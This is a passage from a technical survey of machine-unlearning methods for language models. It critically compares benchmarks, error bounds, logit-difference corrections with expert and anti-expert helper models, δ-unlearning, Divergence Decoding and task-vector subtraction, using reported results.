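Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) created overlap in the questions instead of in the training data. Their benchmark, BLUR, joins a question about forgotten content to an unrelated one about retained content. One prompt asks what Harry Potter sees in the Mirror of Erised and then asks for the name of the kingdom of Iorek Byrnison, a character from a different series of novels. The researchers made such pairs for four existing benchmarks and tested five unlearning methods, all of which change the target's weights.

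The retention score measures how much of the original model's answer to the retained question reappeared in the unlearned model's answer. On the Harry Potter questions, a model unlearned through gradient ascent scored 0.31 when given the retained question alone and 0.14 when given the pair. Scores fell by a factor of two to two and a half for all five methods on Harry Potter, by roughly three on questions about famous people, and by three to six on questions about hazardous biology and chemistry.

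Some of this fall may not come from unlearning. A model that answers two questions at once often writes less about each, and the main results include no score for the original model on the paired questions. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that word overlap is a poor measure here, and they also give examples. The original model explained Euler's theorem when the question followed one about cloning a virus. After unlearning, it gave a damaged but recognisable explanation when asked about the theorem alone, and no explanation when asked both questions.

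In a second test, the researchers replaced a wrong option in multiple-choice questions with a term from the forget set, such as the name of a viral enzyme in a question about algebra, leaving the right answer unchanged. Accuracy hardly changed for gradient ascent or NPO, but it fell from 0.61 to 0.50 for RMU. RMU disturbs the model's internal activations, and the disturbance evidently spread from the inserted term to the rest of the question.

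Joined questions test whether a method can switch off its correction partway through a response. They don't test facts that belong to both data sets, because each half of the question clearly comes from one set. They also don't test questions whose single answer requires a fact from each set. BLUR describes a more realistic case, asking whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines. Botulinum toxin is both a medicine and a potential weapon, so the question belongs to neither set alone.

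### Shared structure without shared facts

Unlearning can damage retained knowledge even when the two data sets have no facts in common, because a network may use the same internal features for both. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) studied this in image classifiers in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*. Their entanglement score divides the spread of examples within the forget and retain sets by the distance between the two sets, both measured in the model's internal representations of the images. Every unlearning method they tested did worse on highly entangled sets, especially methods that teach the model a wrong label for each forgotten image. The researchers suggest that retained images with similar representations pick up the wrong label too.

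They varied entanglement by choosing different images to forget, so the forget sets may also have differed in other ways. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, kept the data fixed and varied the model. They trained six language models, each with 254 million weights, on English Wikipedia, and used the biology articles, about 3.7 per cent of the text, as the forget set. They confined what the models learned from biology articles to a small group of weights in each layer, for a share of the training steps that ranged from none in the first model to all in the sixth. The more steps they treated this way, the further apart biology and other subjects lay in the model's internal representations.

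They then applied three standard unlearning methods to every model and compared how much the loss on retained text rose at the same level of forgetting. Under RMU and a weighted form of gradient ascent, it rose about a quarter as much in the most separated models as in the most entangled one. With the third method, which trains on retained text while pushing the weights away from their starting values, the difference was only about 1.3-fold and within the margin of error. RMU raises this loss so little that a fourfold difference is small in absolute terms.

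Performance fell more on articles about medicine, chemistry and earth science than on articles about distant subjects. Wybitul and colleagues caution that their training procedure may have changed other properties of the models along with entanglement. Still, the experiment rules out differences in the data or the unlearning method as the explanation.

All three methods change the target model's weights, while a correction during generation does not. But the expert and anti-expert can have the same problem. Fine-tuning an anti-expert on biology will probably also shift its predictions about chemistry, and an expert trained on neither subject won't cancel that shift.

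### The cost of suppressing a supported answer

*What Should Remain After Forgetting?* puts a lower limit on the error that a method makes when it suppresses answers that retained data support. Suppose a method chooses a group of answers to a question, such as the forgotten answer and its paraphrases, and holds their combined probability to at most κ. Let q be the probability that the retrained model gives the same group. If κ is below q, then

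$$\text{TV} \ge q - \kappa$$

$$\text{KL} \ge q \log \frac{q}{\kappa} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-\kappa}$$

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of answers. The suppressed group is one such set, and its gap is at least q − κ, so TV is also at least q − κ. The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) is the average difference between the models' log-probabilities, weighted by the retrained model's probabilities. Grouping answers into suppressed and not suppressed can't increase KL, so the KL for the two groups is a lower bound on the full KL.

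If the retrained model would give the group 0.30 and the method allows it only 0.05, at least 0.25 of the probability is in the wrong place, and the KL divergence is at least

$$0.30 \log\frac{0.30}{0.05} + 0.70\log\frac{0.70}{0.95} \approx 0.54 - 0.21 = 0.32$$

(The difference is 0.32 before rounding.) The cap causes this error, so better training can't reduce it. If the method assigns the answers zero probability, the KL divergence is infinite.

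A developer who suppresses only the exact forgotten answer avoids most of this error, but the model can still paraphrase that answer. Suppressing every related answer stops the paraphrases but also removes answers that the retain set supports.

The paper uses the bound to argue for subtracting an estimated contribution instead of suppressing answers. But the bound depends only on the final probabilities, so it also applies to a bad subtraction. In the example of the name missing from the expert's sample, the correction left a probability of 0.127 where the retrained model would have given 0.60, an error of at least 0.47.

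### EASE: an expert for the boundary

The sampling problem is a reason to choose the expert's training data deliberately. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) observes that nobody can list everything a model should retain, and it tests retention at increasing distances from the forgotten subject. For the Challenger disaster, the closest questions are about the space shuttle Challenger, the next are about the shuttle Columbia and its disaster, and the furthest are about other accidents and missions. A developer limited to a small sample has the most reason to include the closest material, because an anti-expert is most likely to confuse it with the forget set.

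EASE selects its retained examples this way. A sentence encoder, a model that turns text into vectors so that similar meanings lie close together, compares each retained question with every forget-set question. The retained questions with the closest match form the near-retain set and the others form the far-retain set. Each assistant then learns to predict some of the data and to give flat predictions on the rest:

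| Assistant | Role | Learns to predict | Stays flat on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Anti-expert | Forget set and near-retain set | Far-retain set |
| Compensation | Expert | Near-retain set | Forget set and far-retain set |

The two assistants differ only in how they treat the forget set. This resembles the design in which the anti-expert trains on both sets, but here the retained data is limited to the forget set's closest neighbours. Flat predictions are supposed to cover everything further away, as in ULD.

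EASE gives each assistant its own strength:

$$z_{\text{corrected}}(v \mid c) = z_T(v \mid c) - \alpha_A\, z_A(v \mid c) + \alpha_E\, z_E(v \mid c)$$

When the two strengths are equal, this is the usual formula. The researchers used 0.8 for both with Llama-2-7B on TOFU, but 0.8 and 0.5 with Llama-3.2-3B. Unequal strengths amount to two corrections at once:

$$0.8\,z_A - 0.5\,z_E = 0.5\,(z_A - z_E) + 0.3\,z_A$$

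The first part is the ordinary model difference at strength 0.5, and the second subtracts the anti-expert alone, in the style of ULD, at strength 0.3.

The expert has to cancel the anti-expert's spillover onto retained answers. Suppose, ignoring constants, that the anti-expert's logits equal Δ + s, where s is the spillover, and the expert's logits equal s. At strength 1 for both,

$$z_T - (\Delta + s) + s = z_T - \Delta$$

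and the correction is exact. If the expert's logits miss s by some amount η, the correction is wrong by η. Exact cancellation therefore requires the expert to reproduce the anti-expert's spillover for every token.

Suppose a retained question resembles a forgotten one, and the target gives the right answer a probability of 0.70 and the two wrong answers 0.20 and 0.10. Because of spillover, the anti-expert gives them 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10. If the expert gives the same probabilities as the anti-expert, the right answer stays at 0.70. If the expert has only partly learned the fact and gives 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, the right answer falls to 0.368. That is too low for an answer the model should retain, whereas the same probability was too high in the contaminated expert example because the answer should have been removed.

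*What Should Remain After Forgetting?* also proves that adding the compensation assistant can't increase the smallest achievable error, since setting its strength to zero gives the same correction as leaving it out. The proof assumes the best possible strengths for each question. In practice, a developer has to choose one pair of strengths for all questions, and if the choice is poor, adding the compensation assistant can increase the error.

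The assistants are difficult to train when the same question and answer appear in both the forget set and the near-retain set, because one part of the expert's loss rewards predicting the answer and the other part rewards a flat prediction. EASE is better suited to distinct but similar facts, such as the birthplaces of two authors. TOFU has only this kind of overlap, because each invented author belongs entirely to one set.

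### EASE on TOFU

The table compares EASE with ULD on Llama-2-7B, with scores averaged over three training runs. The combined score is the harmonic mean of a forgetting score and a utility score from OpenUnlearning. The utility column shows TOFU's original measure.

| TOFU task | Model | Combined score | Forget quality | Utility | Overlap, retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Retrained | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 98.5 |
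| 1% | ULD | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 96.7 |
| 1% | EASE | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.64 | 95.4 |
| 5% | Retrained | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 98.1 |
| 5% | ULD | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 88.3 |
| 5% | EASE | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 79.4 |
| 10% | Retrained | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 98.2 |
| 10% | ULD | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 84.2 |
| 10% | EASE | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 82.0 |

On the two larger tasks, EASE's forget quality was closer than ULD's to that of the retrained model. In the paper's main comparison, on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, EASE had the best combined score of any unlearning method in five of six settings. On the 10 per cent task it used only 400 retained questions, while several other methods used all 3,600.

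The evidence that the method protects nearby knowledge is weaker. The expert is meant to prevent damage to retained answers, yet overlap on retained authors was no better than ULD's on any of the three tasks and clearly worse on the 5 per cent task. Utility rose above the retrained model's, as UCD's did.

### Does the choice of retained examples matter?

To test the selection rule, the researchers trained EASE on the 5 per cent task with three different near-retain sets of 40 questions. The combined score was 0.59 with the questions most similar to the forget set, 0.34 with random ones and 0.33 with the least similar ones. Overlap on retained authors was 79 with the most similar questions but below 5 with the other two sets, so the models trained with those two sets could hardly answer anything about the authors they should have kept.

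Other tests in the same paper make this result harder to interpret. The default method picks its 40 questions from a pool of 200. With a larger pool, it finds questions that resemble the forget set even more closely, which ought to help if similarity is what matters. Instead, performance collapsed:

| Change to the default | Combined score | Overlap, retained authors |
|---|---|---|
| None (40 questions from a pool of 200) | 0.56 | 79 |
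| Pool of 500 | 0.22 | 4 |
| Pool of 3,800 | 0.21 | 5 |
| 20 questions | 0.23 | 4 |
| 80 questions | 0.18 | 4 |

The default scores 0.56 here and 0.59 in the first test, although the described settings are the same. Another test used 40 questions chosen for being typical of the retain set, none of which were in EASE's usual choice. This set scored 0.61, compared with 0.62 for the usual choice. Forget quality was lower, at 0.47 compared with 1.00, but retained overlap fell only from 52 to 49.

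The researchers attribute the collapses to a trade-off in which small sets cover too little of the boundary and large ones dilute it. The method may instead be sensitive to its settings, since the researchers kept the strengths and training schedule fixed, and settings that suit one near-retain set may not suit another. Either way, a developer can't assume that the most similar retained examples are the best ones for the expert.

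### Questions about two authors

Like BLUR, *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* tests prompts that mix the two sets. The researchers created 232 composite questions for TOFU's 1 per cent task, each asking for facts about one forgotten author and one retained author. They used Llama-3.2-1B as the target model and compared each response with two reference answers, one for each author.

| Model | Overlap with retained answer | Overlap with forgotten answer | Four-word phrases from forgotten answer |
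|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.255 | 0.374 | 0.225 |
| Retrained | 0.246 | 0.282 | 0.089 |
| NPO | 0.165 | 0.310 | 0.128 |
| ULD | 0.249 | 0.315 | 0.050 |
| EASE | 0.259 | 0.245 | 0.047 |

The paper defines correct unlearning as matching the retrained model, which scores 0.282 on this test. By that standard, EASE removed too much, with a score of 0.245, and ULD removed too little, with 0.315. The paper nevertheless counts EASE's score as a success because it is 22 per cent below ULD's. ULD is slightly closer to the retrained model, 0.033 away compared with EASE's 0.037, and it is also closer in the other two columns. These differences are small and the paper gives no margins of error for them, so this test doesn't favour either method.

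One example shows what excess removal looks like. The question was which award the fictional author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti won and for which book, and whether another author, Jane Morrison, ever used a pseudonym. The retrained model replied vaguely that Al-Kuwaiti "was associated with several French-language literary awards". EASE made up a prize and a book, and misspelled his name as "Basil Mahfruz" although the correct spelling was in the question. Its answer about Morrison was correct. NPO refused to discuss Al-Kuwaiti and left out Morrison.

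A prompt can also supply knowledge that overlaps with the forget set. In another test, the researchers gave each model two true facts about a forgotten author, then asked for a third. The retrained model used these hints, and its overlap with the forgotten answer was 0.41, compared with 0.24 for EASE. The paper treats the lower score as resistance to attack, which is reasonable if the aim is to keep the answer hidden. It also suggests that EASE suppresses information that a model without the forget set could have drawn from the prompt.

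MUSE Books comes closer to real shared knowledge than TOFU because its retain set is an encyclopaedia about the novels in the forget set. The retrained model scored 30.3 on questions about the novels, though guessing may account for part of that, as on MUSE News. ULD averaged 19.3 and EASE 6.8, so the second assistant didn't stop EASE from removing far more than ULD. The researchers designed EASE for cases where the forget and retain data are entangled, but they acknowledge that its estimates can go wrong "especially when forget and retain evidence are highly entangled".

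## Applying a small-model difference to a larger model

A helper with 1 billion weights may learn a text differently from a target with 70 billion. It may learn an author's nationality but not her birthplace, or learn every fact about her less firmly. The correction uses the difference between two small models in place of the forget set's contribution to a large one, so the two must match token by token, at least up to a scale factor.

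### When the two differences are proportional

Let δ be the helpers' difference in log-probabilities, and let p_R be the retrained model's probability. The forget-set contribution Δ is defined as before:

$$\delta(v \mid c) = \log p_A(v \mid c) - \log p_E(v \mid c)$$

$$\Delta(v \mid c) = \log p_T(v \mid c) - \log p_R(v \mid c)$$

Suriyakumar and colleagues assume that δ = mΔ for every possible next token, with the same positive factor m. Their Proposition 1 is that a correction at strength 1/m then recovers the retrained model exactly. The proof takes two lines:

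$$\log p_T - \tfrac{1}{m}\,\delta = \log p_T - \tfrac{1}{m}\, m\Delta = \log p_T - \Delta$$

$$\log p_T - \Delta = \log p_R$$

A slightly weaker assumption is enough. The helpers' difference may also include the same constant for every token, because softmax removes it.

For example, suppose the target gives a forgotten answer a probability of 0.80 and the retrained model would give it 0.20. The odds are 4 to 1 in the target and 1 to 4 in the retrained model, a 16-fold difference. If m is 0.5, the helpers' odds differ 4-fold, and a strength of 2 squares this to give the required 16-fold difference.

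Under the proposition, m can differ between prompts, as long as it is the same for all tokens after a given text. But a developer normally sets one strength for every prompt, which is right everywhere only if m is also the same for every prompt, a much stronger condition. At strength 2, the answer's probability in the example is the correct 0.20 if m is 0.5, but it would be 0.015 if m were 1 and 0.50 if m were 0.25.

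An experiment on company takeovers gives a reason to expect m to vary. In *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias in LLMs*, Merchant and Levy (2025) tried to make the 27-billion-weight model Gemma 3 forget deals it had memorised, using helper models with 4 billion weights. From 294 large deals, they kept those that the large model named in at least three of four attempts and the small model named in at most one of four. Their final test used 41 deals. They discarded deals that the small model already knew because fine-tuning would have changed its predictions less. On those deals m would have been lower, so a strength that suited the other deals would have removed too little.

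Exact proportionality is unlikely even for a single prompt, so Suriyakumar and colleagues also give a looser condition. For tokens that the forget set made more likely, the ratio δ/Δ only has to lie between two positive constants, c₁ and c₂. They suggest using any strength from 1/c₂ to 1/c₁, which they say "approximately aligns" the corrected model with the retrained one.

The accuracy of the approximation depends on how far apart the constants are. The correction leaves a share 1 − αδ/Δ of each token's contribution. If c₁ is 0.5 and c₂ is 1, the suggested strengths run from 1 to 2. At strength 1, some tokens may keep half of their contribution, and at strength 2, the correction may remove twice as much as it should from others. The best compromise is a strength of 2/(c₁ + c₂), or about 1.33, which limits the error to a third of the contribution in either direction. If the contribution multiplied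 a token's odds by 16, the corrected odds could still be off by a factor of up to 2.5.

The condition also leaves out tokens that the forget set made less likely, even though the correction has to restore their probabilities. Where the forget set had no effect, Δ is zero and the ratio is undefined. Most tokens in ordinary text are close to this case, and any difference between the helpers there is an error. Suriyakumar and colleagues offer the argument as an initial intuition and acknowledge that the method has no rigorous guarantee beyond the simple proportional case.

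### How errors build up over an answer

The e^(2ε) bound from *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* doesn't require proportionality, only a limit on the size of the errors. The proof is short. Let e(v) be the amount by which the estimated contribution αδ exceeds the true one, after dropping any constant shared by all tokens. The corrected probability is then

$$p_{\text{corrected}}(v \mid c) = \frac{p_R(v \mid c)\, e^{-e(v)}}{\sum_u p_R(u \mid c)\, e^{-e(u)}}$$

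If no error is larger than ε in either direction, the exponential in the numerator lies between e^(−ε) and e^ε. The denominator is an average of such exponentials, so it lies in the same range. Dividing one by the other gives

$$e^{-2\varepsilon} \le \frac{p_{\text{corrected}}(v \mid c)}{p_R(v \mid c)} \le e^{2\varepsilon}$$

The paper proves this for whole answers, but a correction during generation acts on one token at a time. With an error of up to 0.1 at every token, the limits multiply:

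| Tokens in the answer | Lowest possible ratio | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 0.018 | 55 |

These are worst cases for a particular answer, and the average error is much smaller. The paper gives an upper bound of 2ε on the KL divergence from the retrained model, or 0.2 for ε = 0.1. Hoeffding's lemma gives a tighter bound of ε²/2, or 0.005 per token. KL divergence adds up along a sequence, so it is at most 0.1 for a 20-token answer. Text from the corrected model would therefore look much like text from the retrained model on the whole.

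The worst case is most plausible for the forgotten answer. If the strength is too low, every distinctive token of that answer keeps some of its extra probability, so the errors add up instead of cancelling. An error limit of 0.1 is also hard to meet, because for a token whose odds the forget set raised 16-fold, the strength has to be within about 7 per cent of the correct value.

### δ-unlearning: training the difference on the target

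One way to make a small model's difference fit a larger model is to include the larger model in training. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models*, do this in a method they call δ-unlearning (their δ is a name for the method as a whole). They start with two identical copies of a small model and leave one untouched. They train the other until the combined prediction of all three models forgets:

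$$z_{\text{corrected}}(v \mid c) = z_T(v \mid c) - \alpha\,\big[z_{\text{untouched}}(v \mid c) - z_{\text{unlearned}}(v \mid c)\big]$$

The untouched copy serves as the anti-expert and the unlearned copy as the expert. Their difference is zero at the start, so the target's predictions don't change until training begins. Training changes only the unlearned copy's weights and can use any existing unlearning loss, such as gradient ascent. The developer needs the target's logits but not its weights, and doesn't have to keep the forget set after training.

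This is an easier test of transfer than one with the usual expert and anti-expert, because training adjusts the difference until it works on the target model. The difference still has to carry over to prompts outside the training data.

Huang and colleagues corrected Llama-2-13B with 7-billion-weight helpers at strength 1. The task was to forget ten of TOFU's 200 authors. They adjusted each method's learning rate until its word overlap on the forgotten authors matched the retrained model's, which makes the other columns comparable. These are the results for gradient ascent:

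| Word overlap | Forgotten authors | Retained authors | Real authors | World facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 95.6 | 96.3 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Retrained | 38.9 | 95.8 | 89.5 | 85.5 |
| Gradient ascent on the target itself | 38.8 | 51.2 | 52.3 | 80.2 |
| Gradient ascent through a small helper | 38.6 | 41.0 | 75.0 | 82.1 |

Training through the helper preserved knowledge of real authors much better than direct training, but it did more damage to knowledge of the retained fictional authors, who most resemble the forgotten ones. With each of the other three losses Huang and colleagues tried, direct training also kept more overlap on retained authors.

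They then varied the strength without retraining the helper. In one example, the fact to be forgotten was that the invented author Hina Ameen writes about geology. At strengths of 0.2 and 0.5 the model still gave the right genre, and at 1 it fluently answered "mythology". At 2 the sentence became incoherent, and at 5 the output was gibberish. The helper had learned a difference for strength 1, and larger multiples of that difference were not useful.

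Ji and colleagues obtained much worse results with δ-unlearning on Llama-2-7B. On the task with ten forgotten authors, the version that combines gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model scored zero for both utility and overlap on retained authors, whereas Huang and colleagues had measured an overlap of 46.1 with the same kind of loss. On the 10 per cent task, the best version had a utility of 0.48, against the target's 0.62, but its forget quality was only 0.00004. In the Harry Potter test, where the target was Mistral-7B, the least damaging version had a perplexity of 19.4 on Wikipedia text, about twice the target's 9.8, and average accuracy on general benchmarks fell from 66.9 to 58.7.

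The choice of stopping point probably explains part of the gap. Ji and colleagues used one learning rate for all the competing methods and reported results from the training pass with the highest forget quality, whereas Huang and colleagues tuned the learning rate to match the retrained model's overlap. But poor tuning is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Merchant and Levy tuned the method for a newer Llama model and still measured a utility of 0.13, compared with 1.00 for the target. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* reports combined scores of 0.49, 0.00 and 0.06 on the three TOFU tasks, where the retrained model scores about 0.64. Using a small helper doesn't remove the instability of losses such as gradient ascent, because a helper that diverges also distorts the target's predictions.

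### Correcting a model with 70 billion weights

Suriyakumar and colleagues tested a much larger target, Llama-2-70B, with ordinary 13-billion-parameter helper models. On TOFU's 10 per cent task, its forget quality came close to the retrained model's. Its utility was about 62 per cent, compared with about 45 per cent for the retrained model.

The researchers credit UCD's gains in utility to contrastive decoding. Another explanation is that the expert, which has trained on the retain set, supplies answers of its own. They give no breakdown for the 70-billion-weight model, but they do for the 13-billion-weight target on the same task:

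| Llama-2-13B, TOFU 10% | Baseline | Corrected target |
|---|---|---|
| Retained authors, word overlap | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Retained authors, probability of the answer | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Real authors, word overlap | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Real authors, probability of the answer | 0.42 | 0.50 |

The paper doesn't define the baseline in this table, but it appears to be the retrained model. The correction nearly doubled the probability of answers about the retained authors, which the expert had trained on, and raised it much less for real authors. This supports the second explanation, although the retained-author results varied widely between runs.

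Suriyakumar and colleagues' baseline is also surprisingly weak. Its overlap is 0.41 on retained authors and 0.40 on forgotten ones, whereas Huang and colleagues' retrained model, which was the same size, scored 0.96 and 0.39. The baseline had evidently learned very little about the authors it was supposed to know, which left a lot of room for an expert to add knowledge. If the 70-billion-weight models were similarly undertrained, the jump in utility is little evidence of whether the helpers' difference matched the forget-set contribution.

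### Divergence Decoding's two rules

Merchant and Levy compared helpers of several sizes and kinds. Their method, Divergence Decoding, comes in two versions. The linear rule is the usual formula, and the rank rule is the one that blocks the k tokens with the largest model differences:

$$z_{\text{corrected}}(v \mid c) = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } z_A(v \mid c) - z_E(v \mid c) \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest} \\ z_T(v \mid c) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

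The formula in the 2026 paper ranks tokens by the target's logits minus the expert's, but the paper describes a method that steers the target using the difference between the expert and anti-expert. The 2025 version instead uses the anti-expert's logits minus the expert's, and describes the rule as blocking "the top-k most divergent tokens" between those two models. The later formula is almost certainly a misprint, since the papers write the target as a capital P and the anti-expert as a small p.

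The rule would work much worse if implemented as printed. A large target knows many things that a small expert doesn't, including things unrelated to the forget set. If the target gives the right answer to a chemistry question a probability of 0.90 and the expert gives it 0.10, the printed rule would tend to block that answer. The two helpers would probably give it similar probabilities, so the rule in the 2025 paper would not block it.

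The rank rule only requires the helpers to put the tokens that most need suppressing at the top of the list, which is a weaker condition than proportionality. Multiplying every difference by m doesn't change the order, so the rule works at any m if this condition holds. However, the rule blocks k tokens after every piece of text, including text unrelated to the forget set, where the order is mostly noise. On TOFU, with helpers of 1 billion weights, utility fell from 0.95 at k = 20 to 0.71 at k = 1,000.

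The forgetting score also changed erratically with k, from 0.80 at k = 20 to 0.63 at k = 50 and 0.85 at k = 100. The researchers don't explain this. For testing, they gave each blocked token the target's k-th largest logit, because blocking a token completely makes its loss infinite. Changing k therefore altered both the number of blocked tokens and how far each one's logit fell.

On TOFU, the linear rule at strength 1.5 had a combined score of 0.78, the same as the retrained model. The best competing methods, NPO and RMU, scored 0.67. On MUSE News, the linear rule did slightly better than earlier methods on questions about the articles. The rank rule prevented verbatim copying better than the linear rule did, but some competing methods did better than both.

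### Smaller helpers and trigram models

For TOFU, Merchant and Levy corrected a target of 8 billion weights with helpers of 1 billion and 3 billion:

| Helpers | Strength | Forgetting | Utility | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.0 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| 1 billion | 1.5 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| 3 billion | 1.0 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 3 billion | 1.2 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Retrained model | – | 0.53 | 1.03 | 0.78 |

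Larger helpers got closer to the retrained model at strength 1, but tuning the strength almost eliminated the difference. On MUSE, increasing the helpers' size from 1.3 billion to 2.7 billion weights helped noticeably more. The 2025 paper found that this gain was in answering questions, while smaller helpers were better at preventing verbatim copying.

The smallest helper models were trigram models rather than neural networks. A trigram model predicts the next token from the two before it, using counts of how often each three-token sequence occurs in its training text. One trained on the forget set can serve as the anti-expert, and one trained on the retain set can serve as the expert. These models added almost no computation because the researchers stored all the scores in advance.

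In the 2025 paper, trigram helpers worked well against verbatim copying on MUSE, better than the neural helpers. They also worked on some MUSE questions, mainly those worded like the original articles. On TOFU they failed almost completely. After "the author was born in", a trigram model uses only "born in", so it makes the same prediction for every author, whereas a neural helper can use the name earlier in the question. The difference between two trigram models can therefore identify a distinctive phrase but not a fact that depends on distant words.

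### What the best strength suggests about m

If the difference between the small helper models were m times the target model's difference, the best strength would be 1/m. The best strengths on TOFU were 1.5 for the smaller helpers and 1.2 for the larger ones, which would make m about 0.67 and 0.83. These values are consistent with small models learning less from the same data, which would make their difference smaller than the target's and bring m closer to 1 as the helpers approach the target's size.

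The results on MUSE don't fit this account. For answering questions, the best strength was 0.8 with the smaller helpers and 1.0 with the larger, which would make m 1.25 and 1.0. The smaller pair seems to have reacted more strongly to the forget set. Merchant and Levy used different learning rates for the two sizes, and for MUSE they trained the anti-expert on the forget set alone. So m seems to depend on how the helpers were trained as well as on their size. A strength chosen for one task also may not suit another. Suriyakumar and colleagues found that the best strength on TOFU was 0.5 for one task and 1.0 for the other.

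The estimate also depends on which score the developer tries to match. On TOFU, the forgetting score equals the retrained model's at strength 1.3, not 1.5, with the smaller helpers, and between 1.0 and 1.1 with the larger ones. That would make m about 0.77 for the smaller helpers and 0.95 for the larger ones. The combined score is a poor guide because it can also increase when a model forgets more than the retrained model did. It is 0.74 at strength 1.3 and still 0.76 at strength 3.3, where the forgetting score has risen to 0.79 and utility has begun to fall.

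At a strength near 1.4, the smaller helpers' average scores on TOFU are all close to the retrained model's. This is good evidence that one strength can work on average when the forgotten facts are uniform and all come from the same short stage of training, but it doesn't show that m is the same for each question. A best strength of about 1.5 could also come from a mixture of questions, some with m near 0.5 and others with m near 1. The correction would then remove too little from the first group and too much from the second, and the errors could cancel out in the average.

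### Helpers from other model families

Helpers from a different model family than the target usually split text into different tokens. To match the two vocabularies, Merchant and Levy's method converts each helper token back into text and looks for the same text among the target's tokens. If there is no exact match, it tries shorter and shorter prefixes until it finds one, then applies the helper's difference to all compatible target tokens.

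They tried this on TOFU with small models from three other families. The table shows the linear rule at its best strength for each.

| Helper family | Best strength | Forgetting | Utility | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (same as the target) | 1.5 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Gemma | 2.4 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Qwen | 2.9 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| OLMo | 3.0 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.48 |

The TOFU scores don't support the researchers' description of these helpers as close to the same-family baseline. Each pair lost at least a third of the target's utility, and even the best combined score, 0.59, is below the 0.63 they measured for well-tuned gradient ascent. Strengths of 2.4 to 3.0 would imply an m of only 0.33 to 0.42. When the useful part of the difference is that weak, the strength needed to amplify it also amplifies every unrelated difference between the helpers.

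Helpers from the right family can also fail to match the target in format. The 2025 paper gives the example of a numbered list of stocks. After "1.", the target may predict a company's name while one helper predicts a ticker symbol. If the other helper also predicts the name, the model difference at that point reflects the format instead of the forgotten content. In experiments with Gemma, Merchant and Levy reduced this problem by fine-tuning the helpers on questions and answers that the larger model had written. At strength 2, the corrected model then named far fewer of the memorised takeovers, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 77.9 to 77.6.

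### The cost of running three models

A language model does roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token it processes. For a target with N weights and two helpers with n weights each, the operations per token rise from 2N to 2(N + 2n), a fractional increase of 2n/N. Two helpers of 1 billion weights each add 25 per cent to the work of running a target of 8 billion, and two of 13 billion add 37 per cent for a target of 70 billion. Merchant and Levy timed more than 1,200 combinations of models and found that the measured increase closely followed this formula.

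The method adds little delay because the helpers can run on separate processors at the same time as the target. The main delay comes from moving the logits between processors. This transfer added less than 0.1 per cent to the running time in most combinations, and 0.2 to 0.5 per cent for targets with fewer than 20 billion weights and the largest vocabularies.

The method needs less hardware to train but more to run. Suriyakumar and colleagues trained the helper models for Llama-2-70B on two mid-range L40S GPUs, while gradient ascent on the target model took eight much larger H200s and NPO ran out of memory even on those. Running the corrected model took four H200s instead of one.

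Whether this saves computation depends on how much text the model will process. The 2025 paper compares the method with plain gradient ascent, assuming that both work equally well. Let d_f and d_r be the number of tokens in the forget set and the retain sample, and let both methods train for k passes. The helpers become the more expensive option once the model has processed

$$I = \frac{3k}{2}\left[\frac{N}{n}\,d_f - (d_r + d_f)\right]$$

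tokens. For a target of 8 billion weights, helpers of 1 billion, ten passes, and 1 million tokens in each data set, that point comes after 90 million tokens. An analyst testing a trading strategy on old data may never reach it, but a popular chatbot soon would. If the retain sample is nine times the size of the forget set, as on TOFU's largest task, the formula gives a negative number, so the helpers cost more from the start.

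## Separating the two models' weights

A developer can avoid running three models by subtracting weights instead of logits. The correction happens once, before the target generates any text, and produces a single model of the original size. All the models need the same architecture, because the subtraction pairs each weight in one model with the weight in the same position in another.

### Task vectors

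Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the task vector, which is the change that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. If θ₀ stands for the original weights and θ_A for the weights after fine-tuning on the unwanted material, then

$$\tau_A = \theta_A - \theta_0, \qquad \theta_{\text{corrected}} = \theta_T - \alpha\,\tau_A$$

Adding the vector at strength 1 to the original weights gives the fine-tuned model. Subtracting it moves the weights the same distance in the opposite direction.

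In the best-known test, researchers fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 Large on highly toxic public comments, subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, and had each model write 1,000 continuations of a provocative opening.

| Model | Toxic continuations | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
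| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | over 10¹⁰ |
| Random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |

The random vector had no effect, so the direction of the change matters, not just its size. The rise in perplexity was small partly because the researchers used the largest strength that kept perplexity within 0.5 of the original. Subtraction worked less well on smaller models, lowering the toxic share from 4.3 to 1.8 per cent on GPT-2 Medium and from 3.7 to 2.5 per cent on GPT-2 Small.

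A single task vector contains everything that fine-tuning changed, including style and format. Bringing in an expert gives the counterpart of the usual formula:

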